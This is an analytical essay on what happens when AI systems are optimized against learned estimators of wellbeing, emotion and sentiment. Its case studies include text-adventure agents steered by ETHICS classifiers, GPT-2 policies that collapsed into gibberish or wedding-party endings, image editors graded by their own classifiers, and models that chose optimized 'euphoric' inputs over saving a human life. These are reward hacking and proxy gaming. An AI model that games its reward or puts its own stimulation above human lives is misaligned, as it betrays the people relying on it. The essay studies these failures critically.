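A recommender that used the score to choose among existing videos would probably do reasonably well at first. It would rank cute animals above car crashes, and most viewers would agree. But the soundtrack can't affect the score, so a video of a sleeping puppy would rank equally high with gentle music or with someone screaming. Uploaders who benefited from high scores would have no reason to make the sound pleasant.

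The score also doesn't account for repetition. If the recommender adds up the scores of the clips in a feed, the best feed of 100 clips is the 100 highest-scoring ones, however similar they are. If it can repeat clips, the best feed is the top clip shown 100 times. Boredom is one of the 27 emotions in VCE, but raters reported it for single clips, so the ratings don't measure how boring a clip becomes after many similar ones.

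STAM samples 16 of the roughly 420 frames in a 14-second video at 30 frames a second, so the other 96 per cent have no effect on the score. An uploader who knew which frames it samples could show kittens in those and an advertisement in the rest. Gradient ascent on the video would change only the 16 sampled frames.

The text estimator has a similar weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it cannot reject an input, so it scores even a meaningless string such as "jdkfjlsd". A wide enough search over strings could well find nonsense that scores above 15.2. The raters never compared nonsense with a lottery win, so the estimator was never trained to score the nonsense lower.

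Mazeika and colleagues worry about a future of mindless stimulation like the one in the novel *Brave New World*, so they propose that AI systems also aim for "emodiversity", the variety of emotions people feel. For a single video, they calculate it as exp(−Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ), where yᵢ is emotion i's share of the response. A video that evokes only amusement scores 1, and one that evokes four emotions equally scores 4.

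Rewarding emodiversity would discourage a feed of nothing but puppies if the recommender calculated it over everything one person watches. Calculated per video, it measures the variety of emotions across viewers. If half the viewers feel only amusement and the other half only disgust, the video gets a 2, although each viewer felt one emotion. A search for high emodiversity could then favour videos that divide their audience. The researchers mention the option of leaving negative emotions out of the calculation, which would fix this example but not the general problem.

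### Steering agents in text adventures

A wellbeing score can also guide actions. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used models trained on ETHICS to restrain agents playing 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s. In these games, the player types commands such as "open door". Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking actions that help or harm someone and rating their severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1.

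In expert players' walkthroughs of the games, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were annotated as immoral. An agent that learns only from points will therefore learn some harmful behaviour.

The agent has two parts. A language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and a second network estimates Q(c, a), the future game reward from giving command a in situation c. The steering changes this estimate to

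Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

Here f(a) is a learned score for how immoral the command is, and 1[…] equals 1 if that score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10. The agent chooses commands with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so this penalty cuts a flagged command's odds by a factor of about 22,000.

Suppose stealing a lamp has a Q of 4 and opening a door has a Q of 3. Without steering, or if the model misses the theft, the agent will usually steal the lamp. If the model flags the theft, the Q of stealing the lamp falls to −6 and the agent opens the door.

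The main variant scored commands for wrongness rather than pleasantness, using a RoBERTa-large model trained on another part of ETHICS, in which people judged whether an action was clearly wrong. A variant called Utility Shaping used the pleasantness model instead, and flagged a command if its pleasantness score fell below −1.92. The researchers set each model's threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of acceptable commands in a separate test.

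| Source of the steering | Harm to others per episode | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Pleasantness model | 2.44 | 3.96 |
| Wrongness model | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| The games' own annotations | 0.13 | 3.52 |

Harm here is the total severity of the immoral actions an agent takes against others. The pleasantness model reduced it by 22 per cent and the wrongness model by 39 per cent, without much effect on progress in the games. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent for the wrongness model, which doesn't match its own averages.) The pleasantness model was also less reliable, reducing harm in 17 of the 25 games, compared with 22 for the wrongness model. In the detective game *Deadline*, harm rose from 4.52 to 6.96. The pleasantness model did better on the most severe actions, with an average of 0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054 for the wrongness model.

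A separate test by Hendrycks and colleagues helps explain the difference. They checked how often each model ranked a random immoral command as worse than a random acceptable one. The wrongness model did so 72.5 per cent of the time and the pleasantness model 59.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This is probably because the pleasantness model's training scenarios are about how things feel for the person in them, and stealing a jewel can be very pleasant for the thief. Murder probably sounds unpleasant even for the murderer, which would fit the model's better result on severe actions.

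This method puts fairly little optimization pressure on the estimator. A command with a pleasantness of 10 gets no advantage over one with a pleasantness of −1, so the agent gains nothing by searching for extreme scores. It still gains from harmful commands that earn points if the model fails to flag them. The threshold also seems to help with noise. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the wrongness score, harm rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08 per cent.

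Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, scored the effect on other people directly. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which the player picks from listed choices. Human annotations record "disutility", meaning choices that reduce other characters' wellbeing. The researchers trained classifiers to predict this and other attributes, with an average accuracy of 88.8 per cent, and mixed the results into an already trained agent's choices:

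π(a) = (1 − α) · P_game(a) + α · P_classifier(a).

The unsteered agent had a disutility of 176.6, on a scale where random play is 100. Disutility fell to 102.5 with an even mixture (α = 0.5) and to 96.4 with the classifier alone (α = 1). But game points, averaged over agents steered on different attributes, also fell, from 29.7 to 15.6 and then to 11.9, compared with 12.0 for random play. The fully steered agent thus did about as well as random play on both measures, while an agent that used the true annotations reached a disutility of 66.4.

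An older method, which penalized predicted harm while the agent was still learning the game, did much better on this trade-off, with a disutility of 106.3 and 27.7 points. An agent penalized during training can look for harmless ways to win, whereas mixing only changes the choices of an agent that has already learned the harmful ways. But such training also gives the agent many more chances to find harmful choices that the classifier misses. The human annotations in these games would reveal those choices, but a designer who had only the classifier's score would have no such check.

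### How well current models predict these judgements

All the estimators from 2020 to 2022 are small and old by current standards. Accuracy on VCE is usually measured by how often a model's top-ranked emotion is among the raters' top three. The best model in the original paper reached 68.9 per cent. *StimuVAR* (2024) reached 73.5 per cent by fine-tuning a language model that takes video as input. It also tested eight general video models from 2023 and 2024 without such training, and they scored between 21 and 39 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for answering "amusement" every time.

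General models have since become good at this for photographs. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, had 17 models rate the pleasantness of 900 images that 822 people had helped to rate. The correlation with the human averages ran from 0.837 to 0.923, with a median of 0.891 and Claude Opus 5 at the top. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.891 would put about 85 per cent of random pairs in the right order. That is close to STAM's result on V2V, but these models had no special training for the task. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the V2V pairs weren't random.)

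All 17 models ranked the images much as people did but spread their ratings more widely. The wider spread matters little for choosing the best image, but it would make the expected benefit look larger than it is.

The same models predicted differences between people very poorly. When the researchers asked for an older adult's view, 16 of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average than for a young adult. On 54 pleasant images with sensitive content, the models' ratings were 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale for an older adult, but older participants rated these images 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Only 41 participants were 60 or over, so the size of the human difference is uncertain. Across all the images, after adjusting for overall pleasantness, the models' age differences had almost no correlation with the human ones. The highest correlation was 0.093, when about 0.6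 was attainable.

The models' results for age did correlate with each other, at 0.43 on average. So if a designer used a second model to check the first, it would often make the same mistake.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on three other sets of images. Correlations for pleasantness were above 0.84, newer models tended to do better, and models overestimated how strongly people react. Correlations for arousal, meaning how stirred up an image makes people feel, were much weaker, at 0.44 to 0.52. Giving the models a rater's age, sex, country and current mood made little consistent difference.

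Scoring videos is difficult partly because people disagree about them. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by people and Google's Gemini of 80 emotions for 550 short clips. Gemini's ratings of a clip had an average correlation of 0.374 with the human ratings. Two small groups of people, with two raters per emotion in each, had a correlation of only 0.313 with each other. Gemini was good at identifying a clip's broad category of emotion but weaker at predicting the exact response to a single clip.

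Researchers have also asked language models to predict how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole, which is closer to what Hibbard wanted in 2005. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gave four models survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries that included age, work, health and how free they felt. The predictions were more accurate in some countries than in others. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. Their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did, but largely kept the link between satisfaction and social and economic circumstances.

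Such a model could help estimate how well someone's life is going. A video recommender would need to know how much an evening of videos changes how well it is going, and researchers can't learn that from a single survey because the people in it differ in many other ways.

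## A language model trained to write positive text

The agents in the text adventures had no reason to seek very high pleasantness scores, but researchers at OpenAI trained policies to seek high scores from a sentiment model, which predicts how positive a piece of text sounds. A sentiment model isn't quite a wellbeing estimator, because cheerful text may do its reader no good, but the two are similar enough for the results to be informative.

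### Every story reaches a wedding party

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by a researcher who writes as Janus, describes the best-known case. Paul Christiano, who had worked on these methods at OpenAI, told Janus that a team there had accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a model of positive sentiment. The policy's continuations ended up at a wedding party, whatever opening the team gave it. The story usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the policy wrote a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party.

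This is a second-hand recollection, not a published experiment. Janus introduces it as "something like this" and gives no model size, number of prompts or scores. Christiano said that the team had tried only openings from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI didn't look into it further. The post's original title also blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback for the repetitive answers of another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, but Janus later learned that OpenAI had probably not trained that model this way. The wedding story seems more reliable, since Christiano commented on the post and didn't dispute it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats the story but credits it to Christiano, so it adds no independent evidence.

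In the discussion, Christiano suggested that the sentiment predictor was weak and probably gave weddings much higher scores than other happy events, so a wedding would be the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. This is a guess, since nobody has published the predictor's scores.

If the reward is a classifier's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that a text is positive, it keeps rising as the classifier's confidence grows. OpenAI's published sentiment experiment used this reward. A scene with a p of 0.95 earns 2.9, and one with a p of 0.9997 earns about 8. Two sisters making up after a long quarrel might please readers more than a wedding does, but a weak classifier could give their scene a lower p because of the quarrel. Training would then favour the wedding because it is more obviously positive, even if readers found the sisters' scene more positive.

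### The published experiment

Christiano also co-wrote the 2019 paper in which Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels. The wedding policy may have come from the same work, though Janus doesn't say so.

For one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its log odds as the reward. The language model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 24 more. The classifier scored the excerpt and the continuation together, but the score did not measure whether the continuation followed from the excerpt. The researchers relied on the penalty for diverging from the starting model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

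Without that penalty, the policy reached an average score of about 8.0, equivalent to a classifier probability of 99.97 per cent that its text was positive. The paper prints two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are the same string, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding a bonus for more random output produced some variation, but the text was still gibberish, with "Love this ride" appearing repeatedly.

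In tests with a smaller version of GPT-2, they found that the further they let the policy move from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, the higher its score rose and the less natural its text became. They also estimated the best possible score at each distance by drawing many continuations from the starting model and giving more weight to the high-scoring ones. After training on two million continuations, the policy still scored well below this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can look fairly harmless because training stopped early, even if worse text would earn a higher reward. The measurements don't show at what distance readers would have begun to dislike the text, because nobody rated it along the way.

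Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy on 5,000 of people's judgements of which of four continuations was happiest. Human labellers preferred its text to that of the review-trained policy for 77 per cent of excerpts. The review-trained policy's text sometimes reads like a favourable customer review. In one excerpt, a woman faces a man and rises "as calmly as possible", and the policy continues with "I love this. I love this whole room."

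The human-trained policy also beat the original GPT-2 for 88 per cent of excerpts. But the same contractor supplied the labellers for both training and testing, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows only that the policy fits its labellers. In a related experiment, a policy trained to summarize articles learned to copy whole sentences. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labellers strongly preferred these copies to summaries written by people, while the researchers thought the human summaries were better.

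The researchers let the human-trained policy drift by 10 nats. By the usual formula, picking the best of about 60,000 candidates would produce the same drift. The paper's random samples from this policy look like a milder version of the wedding parties. Across three excerpts, seven of the policy's nine continuations mention a smile, compared with none of the original GPT-2's nine. In one excerpt, three people enter a police station after discussing some men who have terrified the villagers, and somebody smiles at them in all three of the trained policy's continuations. In the scene with Ailia, GPT-2 wrote "I will not fight" and a threat about one last chance, while the trained policy wrote about Gunnar's pretty blue eyes, "filled with contentment".

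A programming mistake produced a more extreme result by reversing the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to write the text that labellers would rate lowest. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so together the two changes still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

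This is good evidence for part of Christiano's explanation. It shows that a policy can stay fluent and still produce the same kind of content from every opening if that content has the most extreme score, but not that a sentiment model would give weddings that score.

### Why one ending wins everywhere

Suppose a policy has to finish two stories, one about a widow sorting through her husband's letters and the other about a girl looking for her lost dog. The table gives invented positivity scores for three possible endings. The last two columns add as many as 6 points for how well the ending fits each story.

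| Ending | Positivity alone | Positivity plus fit: the widow | Positivity plus fit: the girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a letter thanking her for their life together | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| The dog comes home | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Everyone goes to a wedding party | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If the reward measures only positivity, the policy does best by ending both the widow's story and the girl's with the wedding, because the opening has no effect on which ending scores highest. If the reward also measures how well the ending fits the opening, the best ending is the letter for the widow's story and the dog's return for the girl's.

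The weight given to fit also matters. If the designer halves the points for fit, the dog's return still outscores the wedding, 10 to 9.5, but the letter scores only 8. The widow's story is the first to lose its own ending because its best ending is only mildly happy. A designer who tested the policy only on cheerful stories might not notice the problem.

Ziegler and colleagues had no separate score for fit, but their penalty partly served the same purpose, since a model trained on novels rarely follows a widow's letters with a wedding party. If the starting model is 10,000 times as likely to write the letter ending, the penalty puts the wedding ending at a disadvantage of β · ln(10,000), or 9.2β. The wedding ending scores 4 points higher on positivity, so it becomes the more likely ending once β falls below about 0.43.

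The same arithmetic could explain the section break. Novels often change scene after one, so a break may make a wedding much more likely under the starting model. If the wedding is then only 100 times less likely than the letter, its extra penalty shrinks to 4.6β, and it scores higher than the letter at any β below about 0.87. This assumes that the wedding policy was trained with a similar penalty, which would also help explain why its stories stayed readable.

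Janus suggested that printing a section break might be an early example of power-seeking, meaning a move towards states with more options, because the break frees the policy from what the story has already established. Janus predicted that the policy would do this more often when the story offered no short, plausible route to a wedding. Another participant in the discussion doubted the interpretation, because OpenAI's usual training rewards each piece of text separately and a policy gains nothing from what happens after its piece ends. The doubt seems justified. The wedding comes right after the break, in the same continuation, so the reward for the wedding is enough to reinforce the break. The arithmetic above also leads to Janus's prediction without assuming that the policy seeks power.

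Rewarding fit brings back variety between stories, but it doesn't give the girl's story a different ending each time. Suppose the ending where the dog comes home scores 13, and another good ending, where a neighbour has been looking after the dog, scores 12.9. A policy that alternates between them averages 12.95, so without a penalty it does best by always having the dog come home. As Christiano pointed out in the same discussion, the general problem is that the reward model scores one reply at a time, so the reward can't depend on what else the policy tends to write, although people's preferences do.

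The model text-davinci-002 was repetitive in this narrower way. Conjecture reports that it answered the question "Are bugs real?" almost identically every time, saying that there is no one answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Its stock answers varied with the question, whereas the wedding policy steered everything towards weddings. Christiano explained that OpenAI had optimized text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked, and different requests call for different replies.

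Lost variety is hard to restore. Janus tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but the replies became incoherent before they became usefully varied. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a similar loss of variety in many models after training on human preferences, including models that refuse to write unrhymed poems.

### Happy text and its readers

The gibberish and the wedding stories both score well on predicted positivity and ignore the opening, but they are different failures. The gibberish is an adversarial input, and any reader can see that the classifier is wrong. The wedding stories are saccharine but fluent, and most readers would agree that a wedding party is a happy scene. If a designer checked the sentiment model by asking people how positive each continuation was, the wedding stories would probably pass. The designer would have to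 read several together, or read each one with its opening, to see the problem.

A better sentiment model might score the sisters' reconciliation as highly as a wedding, so more than one kind of ending would earn the policy a high reward. But training would still discourage the policy from leaving a sad story sad.

Even a perfect sentiment model would measure only the mood of the text. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to pick the "most positive and happy continuation" and to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. They didn't ask the labellers how the text made them feel. Labellers often disagreed even about the text's mood. Two labellers chose the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and two of the researchers agreed 62 per cent of the time.

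One of the Reddit posts in the summarizing experiment shows that a text's mood can differ greatly from its effect on someone. The writer, a musician, comes close to tears at a favourite singer's songs and can listen to only a few at a time. They have been through some hard things, feel that the music gets some of it out, and are "incredibly thankful" for it. Rewarding a policy for positive text would not train it to write anything like those songs.

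## Images altered to raise predicted positive emotion

Researchers have also optimized images against models that predict emotion. In several of these studies, people rated the finished images. Most of the systems moved human ratings in the intended direction, though sometimes by much less than the model predicted.

### One direction for every image

In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) studied what makes an image memorable, beautiful or pleasant. Their method starts with BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers z and a category such as "cheeseburger" into a realistic image G(z). A second network, the assessor A, scores the image. To score valence, they further trained an existing image network on Emotion6, a database of images labelled with emotions.

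The generator and the assessor then stay fixed while the computer looks for a direction θ, which is a list of numbers as long as z. Adding α times θ to z produces an edited image, and training adjusts θ to minimize

(A(G(z + αθ)) − (A(G(z)) + α))²

over 400,000 random starting lists. Suppose an image scores 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the edited image should score 0.7. If it scores only 0.6, the loss is 0.01, and the computer changes θ slightly to reduce it. On new images, the valence score rose by about 0.44 for each unit of α, so an α of 0.2 added about 0.09.

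Edits that raised valence often made images more colourful, blurred their backgrounds and made the skies in landscapes bluer. In one edited image, a teddy bear seemed to smile more. Edits that lowered valence often turned the subject's gaze away from the camera.

Goetschalckx and colleagues tested memorability but didn't ask anyone how pleasant these images were. In the memorability test, workers watched a stream of images and pressed a key whenever one repeated. Raising α from −0.2 to 0.2 roughly doubled the odds that a worker recognized a repeated image. Workers also played this game with images edited for beauty, but this measured only how well people remembered them. In another test, workers tried to tell generated images from real photographs, and edits towards higher memorability didn't make this any easier.

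The paper shows that this kind of search can change how people respond to images, but for valence it shows only which changes raise the assessor's score. An assessor might score blue skies highly because people take pleasant photographs on sunny days, in which case recolouring a grey sky might not make the image more pleasant to viewers.

### An editor that marks its own work

In *Make Me Happier*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built EmoEditor, which takes a picture and a target emotion and makes a new version meant to evoke that emotion. It uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. In one example, it turned a forest fire into a bonfire under a night sky to evoke contentment.

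The estimator is a classifier that sorts images into four positive and four negative emotions, and it gets 73 per cent of test images right. Lin and colleagues used it to label the training images, to choose among the editor's outputs and to measure success. The editor stops once the classifier's confidence in the target emotion is above 0.8 and the image is neither too similar to the source nor too different. If no version meets these conditions within 30 rounds, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. This is close to best-of-30, except that each round edits the previous round's result.

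The classifier rated 50.2 per cent of EmoEditor's images as matching the target emotion, compared with 5.1 per cent without the checking step. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the results with the same model may favour their system.

In another test, 417 people recruited online saw one image from EmoEditor and one from one of five other methods, and chose the image that evoked the target emotion more strongly. The analysis includes only the 27 per cent who passed the attention checks. These participants chose EmoEditor's image 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

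According to the classifier, EmoEditor's images matched the target 50.2 per cent of the time, and those of the five other methods matched it 13.4 per cent of the time on average. If people chose the matching image whenever the classifier classified exactly one of the two as matching, and guessed otherwise, they would choose EmoEditor's image 50 + (50.2 − 13.4)/2, or about 68, per cent of the time. EmoEditor's actual lead over guessing was 6 points, compared with the 18 this calculation predicts.

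The mismatch between predicted and human preferences is clearest for a rival method that chains three existing models. The first describes the picture, GPT-3 suggests a change, and the third makes it. The same formula predicts a 69 per cent preference for EmoEditor over this method, but Lin and colleagues call the two comparable in the human tests. Part of the shortfall is probably noise in the online answers, since ten volunteers in a laboratory preferred EmoEditor more strongly than the online participants did.

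EmoEditor did less well in another team's test. In *EmoKGEdit* (2026), which introduces a competing editor, 32 participants gave EmoEditor's images 2.31 out of 5 for emotion and 2.02 for looks, both the lowest scores of the four methods.

### Making social-media images less intense

Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, wanted to help people spend less time online by making images less emotional. They aimed for neutral valence and the lowest possible arousal, so the edits should raise valence only for unpleasant images. Their estimator, a network trained on 20,460 human-rated images, had an average error of 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal on a scale from 0 to 1.

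The researchers tried three ways of searching for changes that raise the predicted emotion. The simplest adjusts 41 numbers that control properties such as brightness, contrast, colour, blur and zoom. Another adjusts a code for the image's style while keeping its content. The third uses a diffusion model and steers each step towards the target emotion, while a caption of the original keeps the image on the same subject. Only the diffusion method can change what the image shows, such as by adding clothes or making someone look older.

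Fifty-six people rated 12 photographs in their original form, in greyscale and in the three edited forms. The table gives changes in arousal on a nine-point scale. The predicted changes come from the paper's fitted results for a different set of photographs, so the comparison is rough.

| Version | Predicted change in arousal | Rated change in arousal | Rated valence | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
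| Original | – | – | 4.43 | 3.43 |
| Greyscale | – | −0.46 | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| 41 image settings | −0.63 | −0.05 | 4.32 | 3.05 |
| Style code | −0.67 | −0.06 | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| Diffusion | −0.62 | −0.39 | 5.23 | 3.27 |

The diffusion edits produced almost two thirds of the predicted drop in arousal. The other two kinds of edit produced almost none of it, although people noticed the loss of quality. So even an optimizer with only 41 numbers to adjust can improve the score with almost no effect on how people feel.

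The diffusion edits also brought average valence close to the midpoint of 5, but individual photographs may not have become neutral. The researchers had chosen six pleasant and six unpleasant photographs, and ratings of 2 and 8 also average 5. When they analysed the results by photograph instead of by person, the change in valence was no longer statistically significant. The effect seems to vary a lot between photographs, though twelve is a small sample.

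Gebhardt and colleagues then tested whether edited images make people stop scrolling sooner. They gave 182 people a feed of Instagram posts with original, greyscale or diffusion-edited images. After 30 seconds, people could switch to a second feed with unedited images, and the session lasted five minutes either way. People averaged 109 seconds in the first feed with the original images, 107 with greyscale and 102 with the edited images, differences that chance could easily explain. Their ratings of valence and arousal didn't differ reliably between the edited and original feeds either. The results therefore didn't support the preregistered hypotheses.

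An exploratory analysis limited to the 171 people who left the first feed found that they left earlier if the feed was edited or in greyscale. I would not put much weight on this result.

The analysis excludes six people who stayed with the edited images for the full five minutes, but only one who stayed with the originals. Going by the reported averages, the people who left stayed for about 82 seconds with the edited images and 106 seconds with the originals. Most of that 24-second difference comes from excluding the people who stayed the full five minutes.

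### Training a generator to hit a chosen emotion

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the generator itself in *EmoFeedback²*. Users enter a text prompt and the valence and arousal they want, each from 1 to 9. The estimator is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) that they trained further on 14,563 images with human ratings.

The generator is trained with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it makes eight images, the estimator predicts the emotion of each, and training makes the images closest to the target more likely. A KL penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used keeps the generator near its starting point. Because the reward depends on closeness to the target, if a user asks for a valence of 6, an image with a predicted valence of 6 gets a higher reward than one with a predicted valence of 9.

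After training, the vision-language model can also compare the best and worst images and rewrite the prompt. Two rewrites of a plain request for a parade float with eggs and a bird-like creature added a friendly creature, soft feathers, pastel colours and morning light.

Twenty people rated images from 100 prompts without knowing the target valence. Their average ratings differed from the target by 0.62 points, compared with 0.93 for the best rival. A separate prediction model that was not used in training estimated similar errors, 0.51 on one set of prompts and 0.80 on another. When Shu and colleagues raised the target from 2 to 5 or from 5 to 8 for the same prompt, human ratings rose in 87 per cent of pairs.

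An estimator can also underrate a system. In *EmotiCrafter*, Dang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add emotion to prompts, without using an emotion score as the reward. On a scale from −3 to 3, the resulting images missed their target valence by 0.69 according to ratings from 20 students and by 1.51 according to a prediction model. The two figures cover different images, and the students also sorted the images by valence, which may have brought their ratings closer to the targets.

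*MindPilot* (2026) gives some idea of how much a search can achieve when it uses the viewer's own ratings as feedback. Over ten steps, the average rating from 10 participants rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase is equivalent to 1.2 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the diffusion edits of Gebhardt and colleagues.

### Why human ratings mostly follow the scores

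The main reason is probably that these searches stay among natural-looking images. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has over three million colour values, and unrestricted gradient ascent could change all of them. GANalyze can only move along a single direction through a generator that produces photograph-like images. The direction must also work for 400,000 images, so it can't exploit a flaw in the assessor that appears in just one. The direction instead reflects broad patterns, such as colour, that the assessor learned from real photographs.

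Edits that keep a photograph looking natural can still raise the score without changing how people feel, as adjusting the 41 image settings did. The diffusion edits probably worked better because they changed faces, clothes and scenery, which affect people's emotions as well as the estimator's score.

The targets are also moderate. EmoEditor stops once the classifier's confidence passes 0.8, a log odds of 1.4. OpenAI's review-trained policy reached a log odds of about 8 because its reward kept rising with confidence. EmoFeedback² discourages extremes even more, since overshooting the target lowers its reward.

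Finally, Gebhardt and colleagues removed many failures before participants saw them. They chose edit strengths that moved the predictions towards the target without visible artifacts. For the feed, they made eight versions of each of 812 images, and one of them picked the best version by eye. They discarded 47 images because every version had artifacts, and kept only the 268 in which the edit had made a visible difference. A phone that edited every post automatically would also show people the failures. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (2026) uses the same rating design with 54 participants, but avoids this problem because its images were chosen before anyone looked at the edits.

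### Stronger edits

Dang and colleagues varied a scale factor that controls how strongly their network changes the prompt. As they raised it, the predicted emotion came closer to the target but the images matched the prompt less well. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. Gebhardt and colleagues found a similar trade-off, where stronger diffusion edits changed more of the original's content. When they removed the caption and steered by the emotion score alone, the images had more artifacts.

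The share of EmoEditor's images that the classifier matched to the target emotion rose from almost zero to about 50 per cent over 30 rounds, while the measured differences from the source images levelled off after the first few. The later rounds may have made small real improvements or produced images that the classifier overrates. Some edits failed visibly. One meant to make a boy look sad distorted his face, and one meant to make a tiger awe-inspiring replaced it with coastal rocks.

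These results don't show where human ratings would start to fall while the score still rose. GANalyze comes closest to a suitable test, since recognition improved at each of its five settings. But it tested memory, and its settings only went up to 0.2, although training had used values up to 0.5. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* compares strengths of −0.11, −0.12 and −0.13, which are too close together to show a turning point.

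### From a pleasant image to a better life

Most of these tests ask about single images shortly after people see them, and some don't clearly measure feelings. In *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026), 76 participants chose which of two edits better evoked a target emotion, which they could do correctly without feeling anything. *MooD* (2026) reports an average valence error of 0.35 on a nine-point scale, from 33 participants, but even a perfect result would describe only their reaction to the image.

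None of the studies followed people over days or weeks, so they provide no evidence that a more pleasant image does its viewer any lasting good. Lin and colleagues suggest using such edits to treat psychological disorders, but they didn't test them on patients. The feed study measured behaviour, but Gebhardt and colleagues point out that less time online isn't always better, and that people often use social media for its emotional effects. They also suggest that duller images might reduce unhappy comparisons with other people's lives, though they haven't tested this.

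The ratings also cover only the viewer's response. The diffusion edits made some people in the photographs look older or less attractive, and sometimes changed their apparent skin tone. Gebhardt and colleagues attribute this to the estimator, whose training ratings may link such features to emotion.

An edit can also hide something the viewer would want to know. EmoEditor makes a picture of a littered park happier by removing the litter. Someone who saw only the edited version might enjoy it more, but wouldn't know that the park needed cleaning.

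## Inputs optimized for an AI model's own measured wellbeing

The image editors kept their results close to natural photographs, and most aimed for moderate scores. In *AI Wellbeing*, a study from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped both limits. They let a computer change every pixel of an image freely to maximize its score. Unlike the earlier scores, this one measured the wellbeing of the language model that received the image. Two of the researchers, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, had earlier led the work on the video and scenario estimators.

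### Scoring a model by its own choices

Ren and colleagues define functional wellbeing as behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

Their main measure comes from forced choices, in which a model picks which of two experiences it prefers. One of the experiences might be helping a user fake an insurance claim. The researchers then fit a score to each experience, much as the ETHICS scores came from ranked pairs, and estimate a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, hearing a user's good personal news scored 2.30 and debugging code scored 0.70. A jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safety training, scored −1.63, lower than a conversation with a user in crisis (−1.34).

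For comparison with the choices, the researchers also asked models to rate their own state, scored the tone of their replies, and gave them a tool for ending a conversation. These measures agreed more closely in larger models.

People could rate the edited photographs, but a model's wellbeing has no such outside standard. Researchers can only measure the same model in another way.

### Cosy scenes and coloured static

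Ren and colleagues call the inputs that raise the score "euphorics". They can be texts, images, or soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the network in place of words.

Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to find text that a model would choose over the alternatives. The resulting text for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight language model, lists cosy sensations such as sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, grass under bare feet, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand, followed by a string of words for feeling safe and content.

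A language model has no feet and can't drink tea, so the search seems to have found what people write when they describe being happy, much as OpenAI's policy found weddings. The researchers partly caused this by requiring the text to describe something that could plausibly happen. The essayist theposthumanist writes in *When Will Enough Be Enough?* that without this requirement, the optimized text didn't look human at all. The requirement therefore played a similar role to the penalty that kept Ziegler and colleagues' policy from writing gibberish.

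In contrived settings, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* reports that they also preferred cosy afternoons to curing cancer. This may be partly because the models took the question to be which experience is nicer to have. If so, an afternoon in the sun could beat a cure for cancer for the same reason that winning $100,000 outscored saving a million lives in ETHICS.

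The images are 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the search can adjust 196,608 numbers, compared with 41 in the simplest method that Gebhardt and colleagues tried. The search starts from random noise and raises the score by gradient ascent. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, describes one 500-step search against a version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts images. The score began around −2, passed that of the best natural image at about step 75, and settled near 4.5.

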